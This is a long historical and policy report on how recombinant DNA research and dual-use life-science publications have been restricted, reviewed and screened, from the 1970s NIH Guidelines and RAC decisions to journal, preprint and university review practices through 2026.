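On 28 February, the day after the conference closed, the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, making a voluntary agreement a condition of funding. The RAC then spent over a year turning the statement into detailed Guidelines, which NIH (1976) issued on 23 June 1976 and described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

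*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the Guidelines' four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million of the altered bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirmation in animals or people.

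The required pair of containment levels depended on the source of the DNA. A random mixture of DNA fragments from a bird required P3 with EK2. For a single bird fragment that was at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes, a researcher could use P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Mixed DNA from adult primates required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. In January 1977 only the first of these options was available, because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, and few laboratories had the P4 facilities that option required.

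The Guidelines also ruled out six kinds of experiment for the time being. Three were those that Asilomar had deferred, though the RAC could allow exceptions to the ten-litre limit. The other three were making plant diseases worse, releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, and spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, if this could undermine treatment.

The rules bound NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said they would apply them too. Private companies could comply voluntarily. Britain's separate guidelines did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

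### Outcomes by type of experiment

The moratorium and the rules that replaced it affected different experiments in very different ways.

| Type of experiment | July 1974 letter | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH Guidelines, June 1976 | Outcome by mid-1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria toxin genes | Defer | Defer | Bar highly potent toxins | Largely stopped |
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Allow with containment | Bar if it could undermine treatment | Delayed, then partly stopped |
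| Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Defer | Allow most with containment | Allow most with strict containment | Delayed, then redirected |
| Putting other animal DNA into bacteria | Take care | Allow with containment | Allow at P2 to P4 for most animals | Redirected |
| Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Defer if from animal viruses | Defer | Bar | Stopped |

The formal delay was seven months, but some researchers waited much longer. Asilomar allowed certain work with purified virus DNA to resume at once. Most other experiments with animal viruses needed weakened bacteria or plasmids that were not yet ready, and NIH had certified only a few by January 1977. Researchers planning those experiments probably waited two years or more from July 1974.

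These conditions again allowed the tumour-virus work that Berg had put off in 1971. SV40 was classed as a low-risk tumour virus, so a federally funded American laboratory could in principle put SV40 DNA into bacteria at P4 and EK2 containment. In that sense the experiment was delayed by about five years, although Mertz had given up recombinant DNA work.

By contrast, the rules for work with ordinary animal DNA became stricter. The 1974 letter had left this work to researchers' judgement, but by 1976 some of it required the most secure laboratories in the country, because of fears that animal DNA, especially primate DNA, might contain hidden viruses. The rules that ended the moratorium therefore restricted many researchers more than the moratorium had.

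"Stopped" is a provisional label here, since NIH expected to revise the rules and began relaxing them substantially at the end of 1978. The label applies most clearly to federally funded work in the United States.

### Responsible restraint or a defence against regulation?

People usually describe the episode as a model of responsibility. The signatories acted before anyone had been harmed, over a hazard they could not demonstrate, and some gave up their own experiments. Berg had already lost a scientific race partly because of his caution. He later told Grace that the signatories' openness had won scientists a good deal of public trust.

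Critics thought the scientists were protecting their control of the field. Grace finds substantial concern at the time that the government would step in if researchers did not regulate themselves. The reaction to the lawyers at Asilomar and the narrow agenda, which excluded questions on which molecular biologists had no special authority, both fit this. One critic, quoted in Time, said that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Hogness, whose fruit-fly research was an obvious target of the remark, sat on the RAC while it wrote the Guidelines. Curtiss, another member, warned NIH that researchers like himself might appear to have a vested interest in the result.

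The two motives are compatible and seem to have mattered at different times. Hardly anyone outside the field knew about Mertz's experiment in 1971, so fear of legislation is a poor explanation for Berg's decision. It is a much more plausible motive by February 1975. The public letter of 1974, however, is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid outside attention. The moratorium helped bring about congressional hearings, and Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, counts two bills in Congress by March 1977 and fourteen more over the next few years, but none of them became law.

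Watson came to regret his part in the moratorium. At a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, a Yale researcher said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work led to control of cancer. Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily. He signed the letter the following year, but at Asilomar he wanted the pause to end without the proposed restrictions. Grace notes that he soon "firmly changed his mind".

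Later experience largely supports him about the size of the hazard. Scientists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research has been fairly safe. But in 1974 they had little evidence either way, and as Fredrickson points out, much of what they needed to know could come only from the experiments they had deferred. The need for those experiments was a good argument against an indefinite ban, but a weaker one against a short pause followed by work under containment.

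If the hazard had been real, the precautions might not have been enough, because the weakened *E. coli* later proved hardier than its designers had believed. Grace also doubts that the moratorium's success shows the same scientists could have shut down their whole field if the danger had looked much worse, because that would have required a far greater sacrifice than giving up two types of experiment for seven months.

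## What the recombinant DNA rules stopped after 1976

In June 1976 the NIH Guidelines banned six kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. Most of these bans lasted less than six years. In April 1982 NIH dropped its list of prohibitions and began reviewing the most worrying experiments case by case instead. Only one of the six kinds still needs the approval of NIH's director.

| Barred in 1976 | Rule from April 1982 | Later history | Outcome |
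|---|---|---|---|
| Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Allow with containment suited to the pathogen | Still under review by local committees | Delayed, then redirected |
| Copying genes for highly potent toxins | Allow after RAC review and NIH approval | NIH staff can approve it without the director | Delayed |
| Making plant diseases worse | No separate ban | Outside NIH's 2026 draft policy | Unclear |
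| Releasing engineered organisms outdoors | Allow after RAC review and NIH approval | Other federal agencies took over | Delayed |
| Spreading drug resistance that could undermine treatment | Allow after RAC review and NIH approval | Still needs the director's approval | Some projects stopped, others redirected |
| Growing large cultures that make harmful products | Allow with a local committee's approval | Large cultures became routine in industry | Delayed |

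Commercial demand helped loosen the ten-litre limit on cultures. By 1980 NIH had allowed the drug company Eli Lilly to grow insulin-producing bacteria in much larger volumes, and human insulin made this way went on sale in 1982.

### How the RAC made decisions

The RAC could only advise, and NIH's director made the final decision. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes a committee that began with 14 members, all scientists. It gained a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

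The first Guidelines had no procedure for changing them, which Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, came to regret. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

The December 1978 revision set out a procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH would publish in the Federal Register, the government's daily record, at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee then heard comments and voted in public, and the NIH director announced a decision. A scientist who wanted to do a prohibited experiment could request an exception the same way. The biosafety committee at the scientist's institution also had to oversee the work, and from 1978 it had to include at least two outside members.

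### Testing the fear in mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, used mice to test whether gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes could spread them, as Pollack had feared in 1971. They chose polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents but does not appear to infect humans. Mice catch it very easily and then produce antibodies, so a blood test would reveal even a slight infection.

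Their team put the complete DNA of the virus into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and later tested the animals' blood. This was close to a worst case, because most recombinant DNA experiments used fragments that could not have produced a virus.

In May 1977 opponents sued to block the mouse study, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth brought a separate suit to halt all recombinant DNA research. In March 1978 the court refused to block the study. The judge found that NIH had taken "a hard look" at the possible consequences in its environmental impact statement.

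The team published its main results in 1979. In the main tests, living bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some of the purified recombinant DNA caused infection when the researchers injected it, but it was far less infectious than the virus. Putting the virus's DNA into *E. coli* therefore made it less dangerous, at least for this virus and these bacteria. The study could not show what would happen if gut bacteria made a toxin or a hormone. NIH started a wider programme of risk experiments, also in 1979.

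### The relaxations of 1978 to 1982

The first large relaxation of the rules, the December 1978 revision, came before Rowe and Martin published. It lowered containment for many experiments and exempted those that seemed safest. The revision relied mainly on what specialists knew about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

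The polyoma results could support only the later changes to the rules, which *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. It relaxed the rules again in November. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies.

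In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal by David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell to make the Guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties. Susan Gottesman, who chaired a working group on the question, offered an alternative that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the RAC voted for her version by 17 to 3.

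### Was the fear mistaken?

People often take the relaxation of the rules as proof that the scientists of 1974 worried about nothing. Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The specific fear that ordinary work with K-12 would start an epidemic does look mistaken.

The pause was not necessarily a mistake. Fredrickson argues that uncertainty about a risk is itself a reason for caution, and that scientists should respond the same way next time. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, likewise treat the Guidelines as a success that began with researchers' willingness to pause. On this view, the RAC relaxed its rules as it learned more, which is what the Asilomar participants had intended.

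The history supports this reply only in part. Experts on infection, who had been scarce at Asilomar, already knew some of what the RAC later learned. Fredrickson says they had a better idea of how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Consulting them in 1975 might have avoided some of the delay.

Commercial pressure may also explain the loosening of the rules, which came just as companies were beginning to invest in the technology. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) places the rise and fall of the controls in that economic setting. But NIH kept central review for drug-resistance experiments. These deliberately make a disease harder to treat, and a K-12 safety test does not address that risk. This selective relaxation is fairly good evidence that the reviewers were responding to differences in hazard, though it is not conclusive, since companies also had little reason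 to lobby for drug-resistant pathogens.

### Insulin and the uncertified plasmid

In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were trying to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. The Guidelines allowed this only with carriers that NIH had certified as safe. The team's carrier was a new plasmid that the RAC had endorsed but the NIH director had not yet certified. When the researchers realised this, they stopped, destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. They published in June, and NIH certified the first plasmid in July.

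The public learned of the breach that September from a report in *Science*, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the researchers in November. Nobody appears to have lost funding. The rule delayed the project by only weeks, and enforcement depended largely on the laboratory correcting itself.

The containment rules had a larger effect on the race to copy the human insulin gene. Work with human DNA could require a P4 laboratory, so in September 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to use one. The attempt failed because of contamination with rat DNA. By then a team working with Genentech, a new biotechnology company, had made human insulin in bacteria. It had built the gene chemically, which avoided the strict containment required for DNA taken from human cells. The rules redirected the research towards a different technique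 and may have affected who won.

### Martin Cline's patients

The best-known penalty followed an unapproved experiment on people. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), treated two patients with beta-thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia, in Israel and Italy. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed it to recombinant DNA and returned it to them. A UCLA committee was still considering his request to do similar work there, and rejected it that month. The treatment neither helped nor visibly harmed the patients.

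NIH investigated because it funded Cline's laboratory. In 1981 it concluded that he had broken both its rules on human subjects and the recombinant DNA Guidelines. For three years he needed NIH's advance approval for any further work involving human subjects or recombinant DNA. He also resigned as head of his division and lost some of his federal funding.

The UCLA committee stopped the trial in Los Angeles, but neither it nor NIH prevented Cline from treating patients abroad. The penalties came afterward and worked only because he needed NIH's money. They were probably still a serious warning to other researchers, since few US academic scientists could easily do without federal grants.

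Fredrickson's account suggests such leverage was necessary. He writes that by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". But many private companies submitted work to NIH for review even though the Guidelines did not bind them.

### Cambridge and the potato field

People outside the scientific review system stopped work that NIH's rules allowed. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend experiments at the two highest containment levels. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who led the campaign, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory", according to Time.

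The council appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, recommending in January 1977 that the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council agreed in February. Its intervention had delayed some research by about seven months.

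The other dispute was over a proposal by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potato plants with bacteria altered so that they would not help frost form. The RAC first considered the proposal in October 1982 and recommended approval by only 7 votes to 5, and the director postponed a decision. The researchers cut the number of test sites from six to one, and the committee approved the new version by 19 to 0 in April 1983.

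In May 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the test at the request of the Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin. NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, which federal law required it to do. Sirica also barred NIH from approving other releases. An appeals court lifted that wider order in 1985 but kept the block on the Berkeley test. The researchers treated their potato plants in April 1987, after the Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed the plan. A company tested similar bacteria on strawberries the same month.

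The RAC therefore redirected the experiment, and the court delayed it by about three years. The judge found that NIH had skipped a required step, not that the bacteria were dangerous. A committee of biologists could easily miss this kind of legal failing.

### How many requests NIH refused

Nobody seems to have published a total of the requests that the RAC refused or changed. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2008) shows that the appendix in which NIH recorded actions such as approved experiments had reached 117 numbered entries by 2008. NIH kept no matching list of refusals, so these entries cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate.

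Drug resistance offers a partial count. In guidance for researchers, NIH (2019) lists the RAC's discussions of requests to give pathogens resistance to a useful drug, the earliest in 2007 and the latest in 2015. They appear to concern six proposals:

- Two proposals in 2007 involved *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which causes a common sexually transmitted infection. NIH approved both with conditions.
- Two more that year involved species of *Rickettsia*, a group of bacteria that cause typhus and spotted fevers. NIH approved the one for *R. conorii*, but most RAC members present did not support the one for *R. typhi*, and it did not go ahead.
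- A proposal in 2009 again involved *Chlamydia*. NIH approved it in 2010.
- A University of Chicago proposal in 2015 covered three *Rickettsia* species, including *R. typhi*. The RAC opposed it by 11 votes to 0, and NIH (2017) reported that the director had disapproved it in August 2016.

Two refusals in six requests is a far higher rate than for recombinant DNA research as a whole. This is unsurprising, because these were the most worrying requests in the system. The sample is also tiny, so it is compatible with long-run refusal rates from about 4% to 78%. The count leaves out requests before 2007 and any that researchers dropped after talking informally with NIH.

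The *R. typhi* case is one of the clearest examples of scientific review stopping a proposed experiment. Two groups requested permission eight years apart, and neither got it. The refusal also redirected the Chicago researcher to *R. conorii*, where the work could still go ahead because NIH had already approved a similar experiment. The refusal did not bind laboratories abroad or American institutions outside NIH's rules.

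Approval could also come with strict conditions. For *R. conorii*, NIH required high containment, backup power for the security system and a genetic marker to identify the laboratory's strain. Workers had to carry a card with emergency medical contacts, and anyone allergic to the main alternative drugs could not take part.

### From gene therapy to a new policy

In 1983, as laboratory work came to seem safer, the RAC also agreed to help NIH oversee the transfer of genes into patients, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Pink Sheet's *NIH's RAC Rejects "Blanket Prohibition" of rDNA Mammalian Gene Transfer* reports that the committee voted 22 to 0 against a general ban on moving genes between mammals. Its members cited the experiments' value for research and their long-term promise for treatment.

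The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, already had legal authority over gene therapy trials. In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the RAC and leave approval to the FDA (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After objections, NIH kept the committee as a public forum, but in 1997 it gave up its own power to approve individual trials. In April 2019 NIH stopped requiring trial protocols to be submitted to it, which ended the RAC's case-by-case role (NIH, 2019). The committee took a new name and turned to broader questions about emerging technologies. Requests concerning drug resistance still go to NIH's director, but the RAC no longer votes on them.

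NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy that covers biomedical laboratory research with potential risks to human health, including work with pathogens that have not been genetically altered. The 1976 rules applied to experiments that used recombinant DNA, so they could miss equally dangerous ones that did not. The draft would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project.

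The draft would also reduce central control over lower-risk work. Local committees currently need NIH's approval to lower the containment level of any project. Under the proposal, they could decide this themselves for less dangerous microbes, while NIH would still rule on initial requests involving the most dangerous ones (NIH 2026). A single committee member could approve some routine experiments. The policy would not cover plant pathogens that do not cause human disease, although making them more harmful was one of the six things NIH prohibited in 1976.

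Institutions would have to post incident reports online and keep committee minutes in a standard form, which could make refusals easier to count. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after NIH issues the final version.

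## Journals that screen papers for misuse, 2001–2026

The recombinant DNA rules governed how researchers did experiments and left journals to decide what to print. Biologists had much less practice than physicists at considering security when they published. Two events in 2001 forced editors of biology journals to consider it.

In February 2001, the *Journal of Virology* published a study by Australian researchers who had created a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the National Academies report that some people feared terrorists could use such papers as a "roadmap". That autumn, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media, killing five people. The letters had nothing to do with mousepox, but scientists and politicians began to ask whether journals might be helping future attackers.

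The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes the *Journal of Virology*, was among the first to respond. According to the Online Ethics Center, the society introduced formal procedures for reviewers at all 11 of its journals. The society also urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring editors and security experts together, and the Academy held a workshop on 9 January 2003.

### The 2003 statement

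The next day a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately to look for a common approach. They released the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) in Denver on 15 February. It lists only 16 of its signatories as current editors, although Park, in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, described the signatories as 32 journal editors. The others included officials from the White House science office and the Department of Energy, as well as Ariella Rosengard, whose 2002 paper on smallpox had attracted the same criticism as the mousepox study.

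Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but they could not define such information. The signatories agreed that a paper should "be modified, or not be published" if an editor concluded that its potential harm outweighed its benefits. They also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These two commitments conflict whenever the dangerous part of a paper is its method, and the group did not say which should take priority.

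Each journal had to design its own procedure, and few did. Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, named only three publishers that had developed policies since the statement: ASM, Nature Publishing Group and NRC Research Press. In 2017 the National Academies found that editors still had no agreed guidelines on when to modify or refuse a paper.

### How ASM screens a manuscript

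*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at the American Society for Microbiology, which by then had 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins that the US government classes as especially dangerous. Separately, people review the manuscript using a set of questions about how somebody might misuse it.

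Outside referees can also flag security concerns. According to an earlier meeting report in Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, ASM's review forms have checkboxes for this. If a referee ticks one, the editor must make sure somebody considers the problem before the journal decides on the paper. The report also lists typical questions for identifying such work, including whether it would make a pathogen more virulent, help it spread, or let it resist treatment or escape detection.

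Using both software and people makes sense because they are likely to miss different things. Software that checks papers against a list of agents dangerous to humans would probably have missed mousepox, but a referee who had to say whether the work made a virus deadlier would have had good reason to flag it. Software can still flag a paper when a busy referee doesn't take the question seriously.

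The journal's editor-in-chief reviews any flagged manuscript and may send it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board. Few journals could assemble such a group from their own contacts. Later in 2023, the society offered its process to other publishers as a model in *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

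As of 28 February 2023, when Gordon and colleagues published their study, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. It had published some with accompanying editorials.

### How many papers journals refuse

In March 2017, the American Society for Microbiology gave the National Academies figures for nine of its journals. Each year, about 0.04% of submitted manuscripts mentioned one of the 15 agents then covered by the US government's dual-use policy. The journals rejected 0% of manuscripts solely because of dual-use concerns.

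The count of zero is limited evidence because so few papers were candidates for refusal. If the nine journals together received 10,000 manuscripts a year, only four a year would mention a listed agent, or 40 in a decade. By the calculation used earlier for a review board, no refusals among 40 papers is compatible with a long-run refusal rate of up to about 7% for such papers. The count also includes only papers refused solely because of the hazard, so an editor with concerns about both the hazard and the science could reject a paper without adding to it.

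Surveys of editors are harder to interpret. Harris cites a 2011 survey of 127 chief editors of about 292 life-science journals. None had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone, but only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, so the other 116 had probably never faced the decision. Even if almost a quarter of all editors with such experience had ever refused a paper on these grounds, a sample of 11 could plausibly include none of them.

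Nearly 75% of the editors in that survey agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity, and about a third thought national security might require some kind of censorship. Few acted on these views, and nine in ten of the journals without a dual-use policy had no plans to write one.

At least two refusals are known. Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recalls an editor who told an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two manuscripts after failing to resolve its concerns with the authors. One was about smallpox, and its author would not change it to the editor's satisfaction and published it elsewhere. The other modelled anthrax attacks. Harris knew of no other refusals in the decade or so before 2016.

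A larger survey suggests there have been many more such cases. Oltmann (2015), in *Dual Use Research*, emailed 7,500 journal editors in many disciplines. Of the life-science editors who replied, 4.8% had needed to decide whether to publish dual-use research, and 38.9% of those had decided against it. Of the editors in other sciences who replied, 7.2% had faced the same decision, and 48.4% of those had declined to publish.

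Only about 760 editors (10.1%) responded, so the 38.9% describes the decisions of at most a few dozen people. Editors who had dealt with a difficult paper were presumably more willing to answer, and some may have rejected the paper partly for ordinary scientific reasons. Still, Oltmann's results make it hard to believe that there have been only two refusals. It seems more likely that editors refuse papers occasionally and rarely tell anyone.

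Changes to papers are probably more common than refusals. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) notes that editors had persuaded authors to redact or modify details "on several occasions", but gives no total. *Nature* and *Science* do not appear to publish regular counts of the papers they flag, change or refuse. Springer's current policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows editors to seek expert advice, require a separate peer review of the dual-use risk, decline a paper or retract a published one. It states that the risks of an otherwise acceptable paper will outweigh the benefits "only very rarely".

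### Four disputed papers

The best-known disputes all ended in publication. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The journal had already sent proofs to reporters when an assistant secretary at the US health department wrote to object. The journal postponed publication while Academy representatives met officials to hear their concerns. The Academy's governing council then decided to print the paper unchanged, with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts.

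The health department could do little more than object. That October, after a similar dispute over the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, *Science* editor Donald Kennedy wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to withhold an unclassified paper on the grounds that they considered its findings sensitive. The NSABB had recommended publishing the influenza research with extra text about its benefits to public health. *Science* printed its paper with an editorial but without the added text.

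In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two articles on a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, along with a commentary explaining why. The National Academies attribute the decision to the researchers, while Harris treats it as an example of a journal seeking redaction, so it is unclear who first suggested it. Unlike most other cases of withholding, this one was resolved neatly. The sequence became public after tests had shown that existing antitoxins worked, which removed the reason for withholding it.

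The fourth dispute concerned the synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. Critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. Other journals declined the paper, but this only delayed its publication, and *PLOS ONE* published it in 2018. The other journals may have declined it because of the hazard, doubts about its scientific interest, or both.

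*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists several controversies, including those over the horsepox, 1918 influenza and bird flu papers, in which editors, journal committees or outside advisers eventually favoured publication. One reason may be that American policy gave editors little room for compromise. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) explains that under a presidential directive of 1985, unclassified basic research is open to all, with no option between open publication and classification. Classifying a paper is impractical once researchers have done the work in an open laboratory. Editors therefore almost always published in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety and security measures.

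Redaction can also create legal problems for authors. Harris points out that American export rules exempt the results of "fundamental research", but only if scientists publish and share them broadly. Once an author withholds part of a paper, sending that part to a foreign colleague may require a government licence. She does not think this rules out redaction, since a licensing office would at least have an orderly way to decide who should see the information.

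### Why journals act too late

By the time an editor sees a paper, the experiment is over and colleagues may already know the results. An editor who objects must also ask the authors to give up credit for work that their institution and funder allowed.

Harris argues that everyone expected to identify dangerous work has a stake in seeing it done or published, and that editors tend to regard restrictions as an attack on the sharing and replication of results. This might help explain ASM's record, since the society relies heavily on in-house experts for its final judgements.

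An editor's refusal also applies to only one journal. The rejected smallpox manuscript could still be published in another, unlike the physics papers that Gregory Breit's committee held back. If editors disagree about a paper, the most permissive one effectively decides, because the author can keep submitting it after each rejection. Harris suggested that journals adopt a uniform policy of refusing any research that had bypassed earlier risk assessment. Editors could then enforce a decision together without each reassessing the hazard.

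Many editors agree that they should not be the only ones screening for misuse. At the 2008 meeting they asked for review to begin at the start of a project and continue through funding and the research itself. ASM made the same request in 2023, asking for risky projects to be flagged "well before the time of publication". It estimated that much less than 1% of pathogen research in the United States needed additional oversight.

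### Preprints

Authors can now post a paper online as a preprint before any journal has reviewed it or screened it for misuse. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) called on preprint servers to develop screening similar to that of traditional microbiology journals. The servers do check submissions, but they exist to publish quickly. If a journal later finds a paper hazardous, it can do little about a version that has been online for months.

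Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much worrying material is on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, certain techniques and policy terms. Of these, 2,361 (4.5%) matched. They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times each. They flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

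The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 met at least one criterion for dual-use research of concern, 142 met at least one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and some met criteria of both kinds. If the older preprints resembled the recent ones, the method would flag about 550 in all, or 1% of the collection.

That 1% does not estimate how many preprints bioRxiv should have refused, because abstracts seldom contain the details that would make a paper dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also did not have experts check the results on a large scale. The scores depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the preprints an average score of 1.16 across all the criteria, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. The study covered only posted preprints, so it does not show how many bioRxiv rejected.

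The first stage of the study is still a useful check on ASM's figures. A keyword search flagged 4.5% of biology preprints, more than 100 times the 0.04% of ASM manuscripts that mentioned a listed agent. Sharma and colleagues used a much longer list of terms, which probably explains much of the gap. But papers on dangerous microbes should make up a larger share of submissions to microbiology journals than to a server for all of biology, so ASM's figure is a poor guide to how much research deserves further review.

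Sharma and colleagues recommend that servers screen abstracts automatically, and that authors share summaries openly but restrict access to the most hazardous methods. Automatic screening would take little work, but someone would still have to read the flagged papers. At the rate in this study, bioRxiv would have about five a week, which seems manageable for a small expert committee.

### Controlled access to the data

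In October 2025 *Science* published a paper that put restricted access into practice. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. The team did not make any of the proteins.

According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), a White House biosecurity official saw an early version at a workshop in October 2023 and advised the team against distributing it. The researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies and others for ten months to improve the software, and published only after the companies had widely adopted the improvements.

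The researchers then had to decide how much detail to publish. *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The details other scientists needed to check the results were the same ones that could help an attacker, a conflict the 2003 signatories had left unresolved.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a way to restrict access to sensitive data and code. The paper itself is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

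IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information.

Editors did not have this option in earlier disputes. When the NSABB first proposed restricting details of the bird flu research, nobody had the authority to decide who could see them. *Science* now had a committee to make that decision, so it could publish the finding and still let qualified researchers check it. The scheme depends on trusting the people who receive the data, and it cannot stop another team from working out the same methods independently.

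Horvitz hopes other fields will copy the scheme. It suited his team's problem unusually well because the companies could fix their software before an attacker learned of the weakness. For a paper on how to make a virus spread more easily, the equivalent fix might be a new vaccine, which could take years to develop and distribute.

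## Dual-use review boards in universities and agencies

Journal editors wanted hazardous projects reviewed before the experiments began, as Gerald Fink's committee had proposed in its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Most American universities did not have to set up boards to do this until 2015, and the agencies that fund the research still publish little about what reviewers change or refuse.

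### From the Fink report to university committees

The Fink report listed seven classes of experiment that deserved review in advance. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
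- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The list describes results and names no organisms, so it would have covered the Australian mousepox study of 2001. The committee hoped to build on the review system that universities already had for recombinant DNA. It was asking a lot of biologists, who had little experience with security. The National Academies attribute this inexperience partly to the treaty banning biological weapons, which had made such weapons seem irrelevant to ordinary research.

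The US government first responded by creating the NSABB in 2005, but it did not make review compulsory until later. In March 2012, during the dispute over two bird flu papers, the government told its funding agencies to look for dual-use research of concern (DURC) among the projects they supported. A second policy, issued in September 2014 and in force a year later, required an institutional review entity (IRE) at any institution that received federal money for life-science research and worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins.

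These policies were narrower than Fink's proposal. A project needed full review only if it used one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven listed effects. The effects resembled Fink's classes, with a few changes, such as adding the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents, so the experiment that had done much to start the debate would not have needed review. The SARS coronavirus was not listed either, although a separate federal law already controlled who could possess it.

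### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a university microbiologist wants NIH money to study how one of the 15 agents evades the immune system. Under the 2014 policy, she first checks her own project against the list of agents. Because it uses one, she sends it to the IRE with her own assessment of whether it could produce any of the seven effects. If she had reported that it used none of the agents, the IRE would not have had to see it.

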